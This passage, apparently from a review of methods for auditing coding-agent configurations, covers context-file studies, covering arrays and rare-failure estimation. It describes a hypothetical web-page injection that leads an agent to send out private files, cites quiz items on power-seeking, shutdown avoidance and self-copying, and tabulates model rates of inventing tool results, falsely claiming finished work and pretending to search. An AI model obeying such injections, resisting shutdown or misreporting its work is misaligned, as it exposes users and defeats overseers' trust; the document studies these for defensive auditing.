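In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured whether context files help agents finish their work. They ran four combinations of model and harness on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a standard collection of real bug reports, and on 138 new tasks from 12 lesser-known projects. Compared with having no file, files that the agents generated for themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these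 differences was statistically significant. Cost rose by 20% and 23% with generated files and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect on efficiency in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They gave Codex 124 small tasks from 10 projects, once with the project's AGENTS.md file and once without it. With the file, the median running time fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median output fell from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens.

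The findings do not conflict on success, because Lulla and colleagues did not test whether the code was correct and only checked 50 of the tasks to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt. They do conflict on efficiency, and Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, suggests that the choice of agent explains this. Khatri ran Claude Code and Codex on 15 shared tasks and found that each of 6 tasks was borderline for only one of the agents, meaning that this agent sometimes passed it and sometimes failed. A context file can change the result only on tasks that are borderline for the agent, so studies of different agents could reach different conclusions from the same tasks.

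That is a useful warning for anyone choosing test tasks, but it doesn't explain the conflict over efficiency. Khatri describes Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment as a study of Claude agents, yet they also ran Codex. With GPT-5.2, Codex's average cost per task also rose when it had the developers' files, from $0.38 to $0.54, although the margins of error were wide.

The studies also differed in their tasks, context files and measures. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, while Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks averaged 119 lines. Lulla and colleagues also kept only context files that covered conventions, architecture and a description of the project. They measured time and tokens, whereas Gloaguen and colleagues measured price, which also depends on the text the model reads. In Lulla and colleagues' runs, the median input rose slightly while the output fell.

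The contents of each file probably matter most. The context file for one of Khatri's three projects includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the file and 2.44 times with it, and the time per task fell by about a quarter. On another project, with a fast test suite and little to warn about, the agent took longer with the file than without it. Khatri had only five tasks from the first project and treats the finding as exploratory. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents ran more tests when they had a context file, which would add to the cost of running them.

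Success rates in Khatri's experiment varied little, from 53% to 56% for Claude Code and from 53% to 59% for Codex. But with so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point difference.

The behaviour in these experiments is more useful to an auditor than the success rates. Gloaguen and colleagues' agents used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. McMillan's comment went from never appearing to appearing in most functions. So context files can change which commands an agent runs and what it writes without much affecting whether the code passes its tests. If a context file told an agent to skip a security check, the success rate might not reveal it.

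None of these experiments measured harmful behaviour. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a registered plan for an experiment that comes closer. The experiment will test whether context files, skills, MCP servers and permissions change which outside software libraries an agent adds to a project, and whether the agent tells the user about them. An unannounced library can introduce a security flaw that nobody is looking for.

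### Turning the counts into a sample

Suppose an auditor of Claude Code can afford to test 100 configurations. A simple plan would treat the percentages in the table as independent. Leaving out rules, the share of projects with a context file and none of the other six mechanisms would be

0.946 × 0.844 × 0.887 × 0.904 × 0.933 × 0.955 × 0.968 ≈ 0.55.

The auditor would give 55 of the 100 places to that configuration and divide the rest in the same way. But the rarer mechanisms are not independent. If they cluster in the same projects, more projects have none of them. Judging from the percentages alone, the share with none could be anywhere from 44% to 84%.

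Galster and colleagues' dataset is public, so the auditor can draw 100 whole repositories at random and copy each one's configuration files instead of guessing. This keeps the real combinations of mechanisms and the real text, with its contradictions, outdated instructions and usual lack of anything about security. Based on the table's figures, about 95 of the 100 would have a context file, 10 would have skills, and 4 or 5 would have MCP servers.

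A random draw gives every repository the same chance of selection, whether its developers run the agent every hour or tried it once. Auditors can roughly correct for this by weighting repositories by their number of AI-assisted commits, so that a project with 900 is a hundred times as likely to enter the sample as one with 9. The tasks need weighting too, because McMillan's results varied more between tasks than between layouts of the file. A sample with realistic configurations would still give a misleading result if the only tasks were building small new features.

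An auditor can't learn much about configurations with MCP servers from only four or five of them, and servers deserve attention because they give the agent new ways to act. The auditor can therefore sample these configurations more heavily than their share of use, then correct for the oversampling with Li and colleagues' weights. In the table below, half of the sampled configurations have servers, the weights are based on repositories for simplicity, and the failures are invented.

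| Group | Share of repositories | Configurations tested | Weight of each | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With MCP servers | 4.5% | 50 | 0.045 / 0.50 = 0.09 | 5 |
| Without MCP servers | 95.5% | 50 | 0.955 / 0.50 = 1.91 | 1 |

Six of the 100 configurations failed, but the weighted estimate is (5 × 0.09 + 1 × 1.91) / 100, or about 2.4%. The auditor can report this figure and the 10% failure rate among configurations with servers. A proportional sample would have measured that rate on only four or five cases. The 2.4% estimate is still uncertain, because most of it comes from a single failure in the larger group.

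### What the counts leave out

All of these samples come from public repositories, and a bank's private code may come with a very different configuration. Even within GitHub, Galster and colleagues excluded every project created since the start of 2024, including those built with agents from the first day. They also required at least 271 commits and 7 watchers. These thresholds may give small projects too little weight. In the public collection of 138,133 skill files that Wang and colleagues started from, the median repository had no stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

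Much of an agent's configuration is not stored in a repository. In the login example, the user's personal CLAUDE.md and the agent's memory notes together add 1,000 tokens to the context, but neither would appear in any of these counts. Copilot users connect MCP servers through a website, so the repository has no record of them. The context file also doesn't specify which model will read it, and in McMillan's experiment compliance with the same file was 67.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. An auditor who copies a repository has to guess the missing details or use data from the vendor, which can see far more of how its customers set up their agents.

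The search for file names also has gaps. Galster and colleagues list no rules mechanism for Claude Code, so a search based on their list would miss files like the two rules loaded in Anthropic's walkthrough of the login example.

A configuration file's presence also doesn't show that anyone uses it. Galster and colleagues found commits signed by an AI tool in 72% of the repositories with configuration files. The other 28% may contain abandoned experiments, or work by developers who turn the signature off. Agents working without configuration files could be a more important case. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues began with 8,370 repositories to which coding agents were known to have contributed, and found a context file in the main folder of only 1,925. In the other 77%, the agent may have had no project instructions. Galster and colleagues' sample leaves out such projects by design, although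 an empty configuration may be the most common one.

The most serious objection is that a configuration's risk need not be proportional to its use. If one configuration accounts for 1% of runs and fails in one run out of 10, while all the others fail in one out of 10,000, it causes about 91% of all failures. Yet a sample of 100 runs drawn in proportion to use would be expected to include it only once. Use can also shift towards dangerous configurations, because someone who wants an agent to misbehave can look for a configuration in which it does, even if few people have used it before.

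Testing extra configurations with MCP servers helps somewhat, but only with dangers the auditor has thought of in advance. It does little to cover combinations of features. If hooks and MCP servers occurred independently, about one Claude Code project in 700 would have both, and a random sample of 100 projects would include none with both 87% of the time.

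## The view that a small, designed set of configurations is enough

A random sample of 100 Claude Code projects would probably include none with both hooks and MCP servers, but an auditor who chooses the configurations can include one that has both. A handful of well-chosen configurations can between them contain every possible pair of settings, including pairs that nobody thought to worry about. Software engineers call this combinatorial testing and use it on products with too many combinations of options to test them all. The argument for it is that most failures in ordinary software have been found to depend on only one or two settings. People disagree about whether this is also true of agents.

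### How a covering array works

The tester first lists the factors, which are the choices that might affect the result, and the values each factor can take. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also includes constraints, which exclude impossible combinations. Suppose an agent has four factors, each on (1) or off (0): memory, a web tool, a context file, and prompts that ask the user to approve an action. That gives 16 configurations, of which the tester runs five.

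| Configuration | Memory | Web tool | Context file | Approval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | off | off | off | off |
| 0111 | off | on | on | on |
| 1011 | on | off | on | on |
| 1101 | on | on | off | on |
| 1110 | on | on | on | off |

Every pair of factors appears in all four on/off combinations. Both factors are off in 0000. Each of the other four configurations has exactly one factor off, so one has only the first of the pair off, another has only the second off, and the remaining two have both on.

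A table with this property is called a covering array. An array of strength *t* contains every combination of values for any *t* factors, so this one has strength 2 and gives 2-way, or pairwise, coverage. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, print the same array with on and off swapped, and show that pairwise coverage of four switches needs at least five tests.

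*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a larger example, a word processor with ten font options such as bold and italic. The options can be set in 1,024 ways, but 13 tests cover every on/off combination of any three options. There are 120 ways to choose three options from ten, and each choice has eight on/off combinations, making 960 in total. Each test sets all ten options at once, so it covers 120 of these combinations. Eight tests would be enough if no combination were repeated, but some repetition is hard to avoid.

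With *n* factors of *v* values each, the number of tests needed to cover all *t*-way combinations grows in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, so adding factors adds few tests. A control panel with 34 switches has 17 billion settings, but Kuhn and colleagues cover all its 3-way combinations in 33 tests and all its 4-way combinations in 85.

Serra and colleagues give an exact rule for covering pairs of switches. *N* tests can cover up to C(*N* − 1, ⌈*N*/2⌉) switches, where ⌈*N*/2⌉ is *N*/2 rounded up and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Six tests cover 10 switches, seven cover 15 and eight cover 35. The coding agent with eight mechanisms and twenty approved MCP servers has 28 switches, so eight configurations would cover all its pairs if each switch could be set freely.

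But no server can be on while the MCP mechanism is off, and this constraint raises the number to nine, which is still far fewer than 268 million. At least two configurations must have the mechanism off, one with hooks on and one with hooks off. Both have every server off, so the second covers no new pairs of server settings. Twenty servers need eight different combinations of server settings, so a ninth configuration is needed.

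Testers have to build a constraint into the array. If they just delete the tests that break it, they may also lose valid pairs that appear in no other test. As Serra and colleagues point out, forbidden pairs make finding the smallest array NP-hard, so most tools generate a reasonably small one instead.

Raising the strength or the number of values requires many more tests. Kuhn and colleagues demonstrate this with nine Android phone settings, which have three to five values each and give 172,800 configurations.

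| Strength | Tests needed | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Two of the settings have five values each, which gives 25 pairs, so any pairwise array needs at least 25 tests. NIST's free tool can also mix strengths, for example by covering 4-way combinations of a few chosen factors and only pairs of the rest. An auditor could use this to test permissions and tools more thoroughly than, say, the working folder.

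### The failure studies

A covering array of strength *t* contains the conditions for every failure that depends on *t* settings or fewer, so its value depends on how many settings real failures involve. NIST began investigating this in 1999. A 2004 paper by Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined a large distributed database, and the 2010 handbook brings together results from six kinds of software. The table shows the percentage of failures that depended on the given number of factors or fewer.

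| Software | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

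Researchers planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the others arose naturally. Kuhn and colleagues also looked at 3,045 reports of denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. One factor was enough to trigger 93% of them, and none needed more than three.

In every row, most failures needed one or two factors and none needed more than six. According to NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page updated in 2025, nobody has since found a failure that needed more than six. The page therefore describes tests of all 5-way or 6-way combinations as "pseudo exhaustive". Testing only pairs would have missed 38% of the failures in network security. The record may be biased towards simple failures, because a failure that needs ten particular settings would seldom occur, and people can only report failures that have happened.

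The five configurations in the worked array cover every pair of settings, but they can miss a failure that depends on three. None of them has the web tool on with both the context file and the approval prompts off. Suppose a web page instructs the agent to send out private files, and the agent complies only if no context file warns it about such pages and no approval prompt stops it. The agent would pass all five tests. The eight configurations with an even number of factors on (0000, 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010, 1100 and 1111) cover every 3-way combination, and 1100 would expose this failure.

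Kuhn and colleagues suggest starting with pairs and raising the strength, *t*, until the new tests find no more failures, then perhaps trying one level higher to make sure.

Auditors who prefer realistic configurations can still measure combinatorial coverage to find gaps in their samples. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* (2016) reports the share of combinations contained in test suites that engineers designed by conventional methods. A suite for train control contained 83% of pairs but only 10% of 6-way combinations, and six suites for data analytics contained between 12% and 65% of pairs. An auditor could measure a sample of GitHub projects in the same way and add configurations for the missing pairs.

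Whether the NIST results carry over to agents depends partly on why they hold. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that few failures involve many variables because few of the points where a program chooses between two paths do, which may explain the results. They counted the variables in 7,685 such decisions in aircraft software. About 74% of the decisions depended on one variable and 94% on at most two, although one decision depended on 19.

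This explanation fits the harness, which is ordinary software. A permission check might fail only when a sub-agent makes the request and a certain setting is on, and a pairwise array would include that case. The explanation doesn't fit the model, which has no readable branches and can draw on everything in its context at once. Model failures might still depend mostly on one or two settings, but showing that would require separate evidence, such as experiments on whether an agent's components interact.

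### Free text and unclear verdicts

On/off switches suit this method. Context files and memory notes are harder, because the method needs a short list of values for each factor, and Kuhn and colleagues advise no more than eight or ten. Testers can reduce a numeric factor to a few values near its thresholds, but no written rule shows which context files will affect a model in the same way. An auditor could choose a few representatives, such as no file, a short file, and a long file that contradicts itself. The array would combine each of these with each value of every other factor, but it would establish nothing about a different long file. Adding representatives quickly increases the number of configurations, since ten context files and ten sets of memory notes need at least 100 to cover their pairs.

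*STELLAR* (2026) breaks the inputs of language-model applications into features of style, content and perturbation, such as the proportion of misspelled words. Eight features with five values each already give more than 390,000 combinations. The framework explores them with an evolutionary search, which uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next ones, and this exposed more failing inputs than combinatorial tests did. Search is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to find faults, but a search that finds nothing is harder to interpret because it doesn't list the combinations it has ruled out.

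A tester also needs to know what counts as a failure, a difficulty that Kuhn and colleagues call the oracle problem. The easiest solution is to look for crashes. Another is to build checks into the program itself, and in one project on smart cards such checks revealed 80% to 90% of the errors. Auditors can similarly automate checks on an agent's actions, such as whether it deleted a protected file or emailed someone outside the firm. But they need a person or another model to judge whether a summary is honest, and either can be wrong.

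Some properties are a matter of degree, and *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) measures rates instead of passes and failures. Suppose an image classifier is right 90% of the time when the image's scale changes and 80% of the time when its contrast changes. If the two effects are independent, it should be right 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time when both change. A clearly different result would indicate an interaction.

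Arif and colleagues tested five image and language classifiers with one or two changes at a time, and trained a second model to predict the results for three or four changes. The aggregate error was below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the classifiers. This is encouraging for estimates of average accuracy. The method would not help much to detect a dangerous action that an agent takes once in 1,000 runs, because an error of a few percentage points would hide it.

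### What chance adds to the cost

A covering array needs to contain each combination only once if the software always responds to it in the same way, but language models do not. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to the same question. They concluded that arrays for language models may need to repeat each combination, but did not say how many times.

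The number of runs each configuration needs depends on how often the fault appears. Suppose an agent with memory on and approval prompts off fails in 10% of runs. By the calculation behind the rule of three, an auditor needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28.4 runs, rounded up to 29, for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. In the worked array, only configuration 1110 contains this pair. But the auditor doesn't know in advance which pair is faulty, and 18 of the 24 pairs of values appear in just one configuration, so each of the five configurations needs 29 runs, or 145 in total.

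| How often the faulty combination fails | Runs per configuration | 4 switches, all pairs (5 configurations) | 28 switches, all pairs (9) | 10 switches, all triples (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 145 | 261 | 377 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1,495 | 2,691 | 3,887 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 14,975 | 26,955 | 38,935 |

Even with repeats, the designed set takes only 261 runs, while running all 268 million settings of the 28-switch agent 29 times each would take about 7.8 billion. But this saving depends on the assumption that a fault caused by a pair of switches appears however the other 26 are set.

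The auditor can make the repeats more useful by varying the array. Serra and colleagues prove that, if there are no constraints, swapping on and off throughout any column gives another valid array. Doing this to the approval-prompts column in the worked example gives 0001, 0110, 1010, 1100 and 1111. This set includes 1100, which exposes the web-page fault and is missing from the original array. If the auditor alternates between the two arrays for 29 rounds, every pair still gets at least 29 runs, and 1100 gets about 15. If the web-page fault appears in 10% of runs of 1100, the auditor has a 79% chance of seeing it, without any extra runs.

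These figures assume that the agent never fails for any other reason. If it already fails in 5% of runs and the faulty pair raises this to 15%, a single failure is only weak evidence that the pair is at fault. By the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power), the auditor needs about 140 runs of each configuration to distinguish the two rates.

After finding a failure, the auditor also has to work out which settings caused it. Suppose 0111 is the only configuration that fails, and that at most two settings are to blame. Turning memory off cannot be the cause by itself, since 0000 passed. No pair of the three settings that are on can be the cause either, because each pair also appears in a configuration that passed. The remaining possible causes are memory off combined with the web tool, the context file or the approval prompts. Configurations 0100, 0010 and 0001 each test one of these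 combinations. This takes three runs for ordinary software, but 87 for an agent whose fault appears in 10% of runs.

### The order of events

The same settings can produce different behaviour depending on the order of events. An agent might handle a malicious web page safely if the user gives it permission to send email after it opens the page, but not if it already had that permission. A sequence-covering array tests for this by including every order of any *t* events, with other events allowed in between.

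Two tests always cover both orders of every pair of events, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. For four events, six of the 24 possible orders together contain every order of any three. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders, and Kuhn and colleagues cover every order of any three in 14 tests. They report a practical use on a laptop system with eight steps, such as starting an application and connecting devices. About 7,000 of the 40,320 possible orders were valid and distinct, and the final set had 19 tests.

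Engineers could plug in the laptop's devices in any order, but an auditor has less control over the order of events when testing an agent. The auditor can choose when the user sends a message or grants a permission, but the model's output determines when the agent opens a page or loads a skill. To get a particular order, the auditor may have to request each step separately, which makes the test less realistic, or keep rerunning the agent until that order occurs.

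Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo with a sequence-covering array, using it to vary the order of answers in multiple-choice questions rather than the order of events. They asked each question with its original order of four answers and then with six others. The model's choice changed at least once for 21% of the questions on marketing, 50% of those on philosophy and 98% of those on algebra. On four subjects they also tried all 23 alternative orders. The six orders were enough to detect between 78% and 100% of the questions on which the model's choice changed under the full set.

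That is a good result for about a quarter of the work, but some of the changes were probably due to chance, because the model could give different answers to the same version of a question. Extra runs in any order would have turned up some more changes. Repeating the original order several times would have shown how many to expect by chance, much as Hannák and colleagues' control accounts did for web searches.

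Researchers testing agents' tool calls have used looser measures of order. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (2026) counts which pairs of calls directly follow each other, so it would miss a harmful pair separated by an innocent call. It also compares two ways to generate test programs. A generator based on logical rules used every safety-critical function in all three scenarios, while GPT-5-Mini, working from a prompt, missed 20% of them in a smart-home scenario. This is a reason for caution about *Who Tests the Testers?*, in which a language model lists the chains of tool calls to test and decides their length.

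### What researchers have tried

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) describes itself as the first work to adapt the method to deep learning, and found it promising for testing robustness. Much of the later work varies a model's inputs. For example, a project by NIST and Virginia Tech is developing ways to measure whether tests of self-driving cars include enough combinations of lighting, weather and traffic. *FairSense* (2025) is closer to an audit of configurations, because it uses a covering array to choose which configurations of a machine-learning system to study. It then simulates each one many times to see whether the system becomes unfair over the long term. An auditor of agents would also need both designed coverage and repeated runs.

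In *Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2024) propose pairwise coverage for a language-model system that summarises code. The system's prompts, inputs and model settings have about 200,000 combinations, which they reduce to 12. They suggest trying each combination on 20 to 30 pieces of code and having people judge the summaries. The paper reports no results from this method.

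Including every pair of values in at least one test takes far fewer tests than measuring each pair's effect. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a plan for a study of systems that look up documents before they answer, selects 242 of 30,720 configurations. It needs that many because the study would estimate 232 quantities, including 209 for interactions between pairs of values.

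Searches found no published study that uses a covering array, by that name, to test a language-model agent. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines coverage for agents with measures such as the share of available tools that the tests use. An agent with ten tools could reach full tool coverage by using each one in a separate test, even if it never combined two. Other studies have few enough factors to test every combination. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests all 32 combinations of five components, and *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) runs Codex and Claude Code through 144 combinations of six factors, once each.

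*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent with a covering array. The researchers gave Claude Code four optional components for setting up scientific simulations: a document search, notes from earlier tasks, a file checker, and a hook that stops the agent from finishing with invalid files. They ran the eight configurations with an even number of components turned on. The same array covers every 3-way combination of memory, web tool, context file and approval prompts.

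Ho and colleagues wanted to measure how much each component contributed, not to look for faults. On 17 tasks, with three runs of each configuration, the document search lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other components changed it by about 0.01 or less. The more serious failures came on ten harder tasks, where the agent without any components occasionally produced an empty or unreadable file. Three runs are too few to catch such failures reliably, since a fault that occurs in 10% of runs on a given task has only a 27% chance of appearing in three runs. Ho and colleagues also ran only three of the eight configurations on the harder tasks, so they did not test the full array where the agent was most likely to fail.

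## The view that audits should estimate how often bad behaviour occurs

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million runs. An auditor who runs it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of never seeing the harm. If customers run the agent ten million times a day, the harm will happen about ten times a day.

On the statistical view, an auditor should report how often a system fails in use. This doesn't require testing every configuration, just as a pollster doesn't have to question every voter. The auditor can draw runs at random from real use, each with whatever configuration it had, and use the share that go wrong to estimate the rate for all runs. A covering array would not help much with this, because it is designed to find which combinations of settings can fail, not how often they fail in use.

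Random sampling is enough to estimate how often common failures occur. But by the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. The view therefore depends on methods for estimating rates too low to observe directly. Some extrapolate from tests that came close to failing. Others make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate for this.

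### Forecasting from near misses

An auditor who sees a model refuse once can't tell whether it would refuse a million times in a row or had a one in fifty chance of complying. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference using a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's response to the query shows a particular behaviour. An auditor can estimate it by running the same query many times. If the behaviour is producing one specific sentence, the auditor can calculate it directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

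If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that at least one output shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Often a few queries account for most of this risk. Suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a failure, and the last has a one-in-ten chance. That last query accounts for 99.99% of the expected failures. A larger deployment will also include queries with a higher chance of failure than any in testing, so forecasters have to predict how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries.

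To do this, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, implies that for many distributions the logarithm of this share follows a nearly straight line at the top end:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative.

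Let *Q*(*n*) be the score that only one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* = 1/*n*, so −ln *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore

*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, insert the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the result, *Q*, back to a probability with *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, as the number of queries grows tenfold. The formula predicts that it will keep shrinking by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 0.2%, one in 100,000 about 1.7%, and one in a million about 6.5%, all far higher than the probability for any query in the test.

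Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value fit.

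A second experiment comes closer to an audit of configurations because it varied the system prompt. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities. They asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The hardest forecasts were for questions on which no system prompt in the test made the bad answer more likely than not. On these, the forecast of the highest probability of a bad answer was off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. However, a model that picks a bad answer in a quiz might not act on it as an agent.

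The deployments in these experiments were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to ten million runs would mean scaling up by a factor of 10,000, and the forecast would still be based on ten observed values.

### Making rare failures common

In importance sampling, the auditor tests an altered model that fails more often, then estimates how often the original would fail. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so 500 attempts would probably produce none. If the altered model gives the same harmful answers 1,000 times as often, about 50 of its 500 outputs will be harmful. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimated rate for the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

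Real harmful answers do not all become more common by the same factor, so each output *x* has its own weight, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p* and *q* are its probabilities under the original and altered models. Li and colleagues used the same correction for audit logs, and it has the same weakness here. If the altered model almost never produces a kind of failure that the original produces, most estimates will miss it and a few will be much too high.

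Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created the altered model by adding a vector to the original's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also showed that trying each request only once can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled each request 10,000 times.

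*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by training a copy of the model to make that event more likely. Yang and colleagues applied the method to more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For one group of events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. They were motivated by agents that might delete a production database, but they tested events whose true probabilities they could check, such as whether certain tokens appear in a text. They ran these tests on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2.

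A technique from physics avoids the need for an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, it uses the model's internal representations to group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end badly, then copies answers in thinly populated groups and drops some from crowded ones. If a partial answer that represents 1% of the probability is replaced by ten copies, each copy represents 0.1%. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are chosen, though poorly chosen groups make it less precise. An agent's run has natural places to pause, such as after each tool call, but restoring its files and tools to the same state for every copy would be extra work.

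All three methods hold the input fixed and measure randomness in the output. For an agent, the input includes the context files, memory and tool descriptions, so each estimate would apply to only one configuration and task. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An auditor therefore has to sample inputs as well.

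Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, did this for maths problems. They varied the names and numbers in each problem to make about 100,000 versions, and found that the failures clustered. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of failures by the model gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. They started with a uniform sample, noted which values occurred in the failures, and sampled those values more often in the next round. They then used importance weights to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling.

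Configurations fit this format well because each setting is a variable with a list of values. But the procedure can only learn from failures that occurred in its samples. Kim and colleagues left out the combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study, and these combinations most resemble a well-behaved agent.

Another approach works towards the failure in stages, using only the model's replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write excessively long answers. Each stage keeps the prompts that produced the longest answers and generates similar prompts from them. If each stage keeps the top 10%, five stages reach the longest 1 in 100,000 answers. Some estimates took only 200 evaluations. The method works because answers can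 be ranked by length. As Yang and colleagues point out, whether an agent deleted important data is a yes-or-no question, so an auditor would need some other measure of how close a harmless run came to deleting it.

An auditor also has to decide whether underestimates or overestimates are worse. Some estimators return exactly zero when they fail to find the event, and a developer could take that as proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods on small models and found that the ranking depended on how heavily underestimates were penalised. When they were penalised much more than overestimates, a method that tended to guess too high could rank above a less biased one. For a failure that could wipe out a company's data, an estimate that is ten times too high is probably better than one that is too low.

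### Replaying real conversations

While the methods so far start from queries that researchers wrote or generated, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) starts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The OpenAI team removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the team grades the new model's real conversations in the same way to see how accurately the simulation predicted its behaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models.

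The table shows results for GPT-5.4 on the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider most relevant to agents. The team fixed these forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Actual rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
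|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work that is not finished | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting information as true when its own reasoning indicates otherwise | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
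| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

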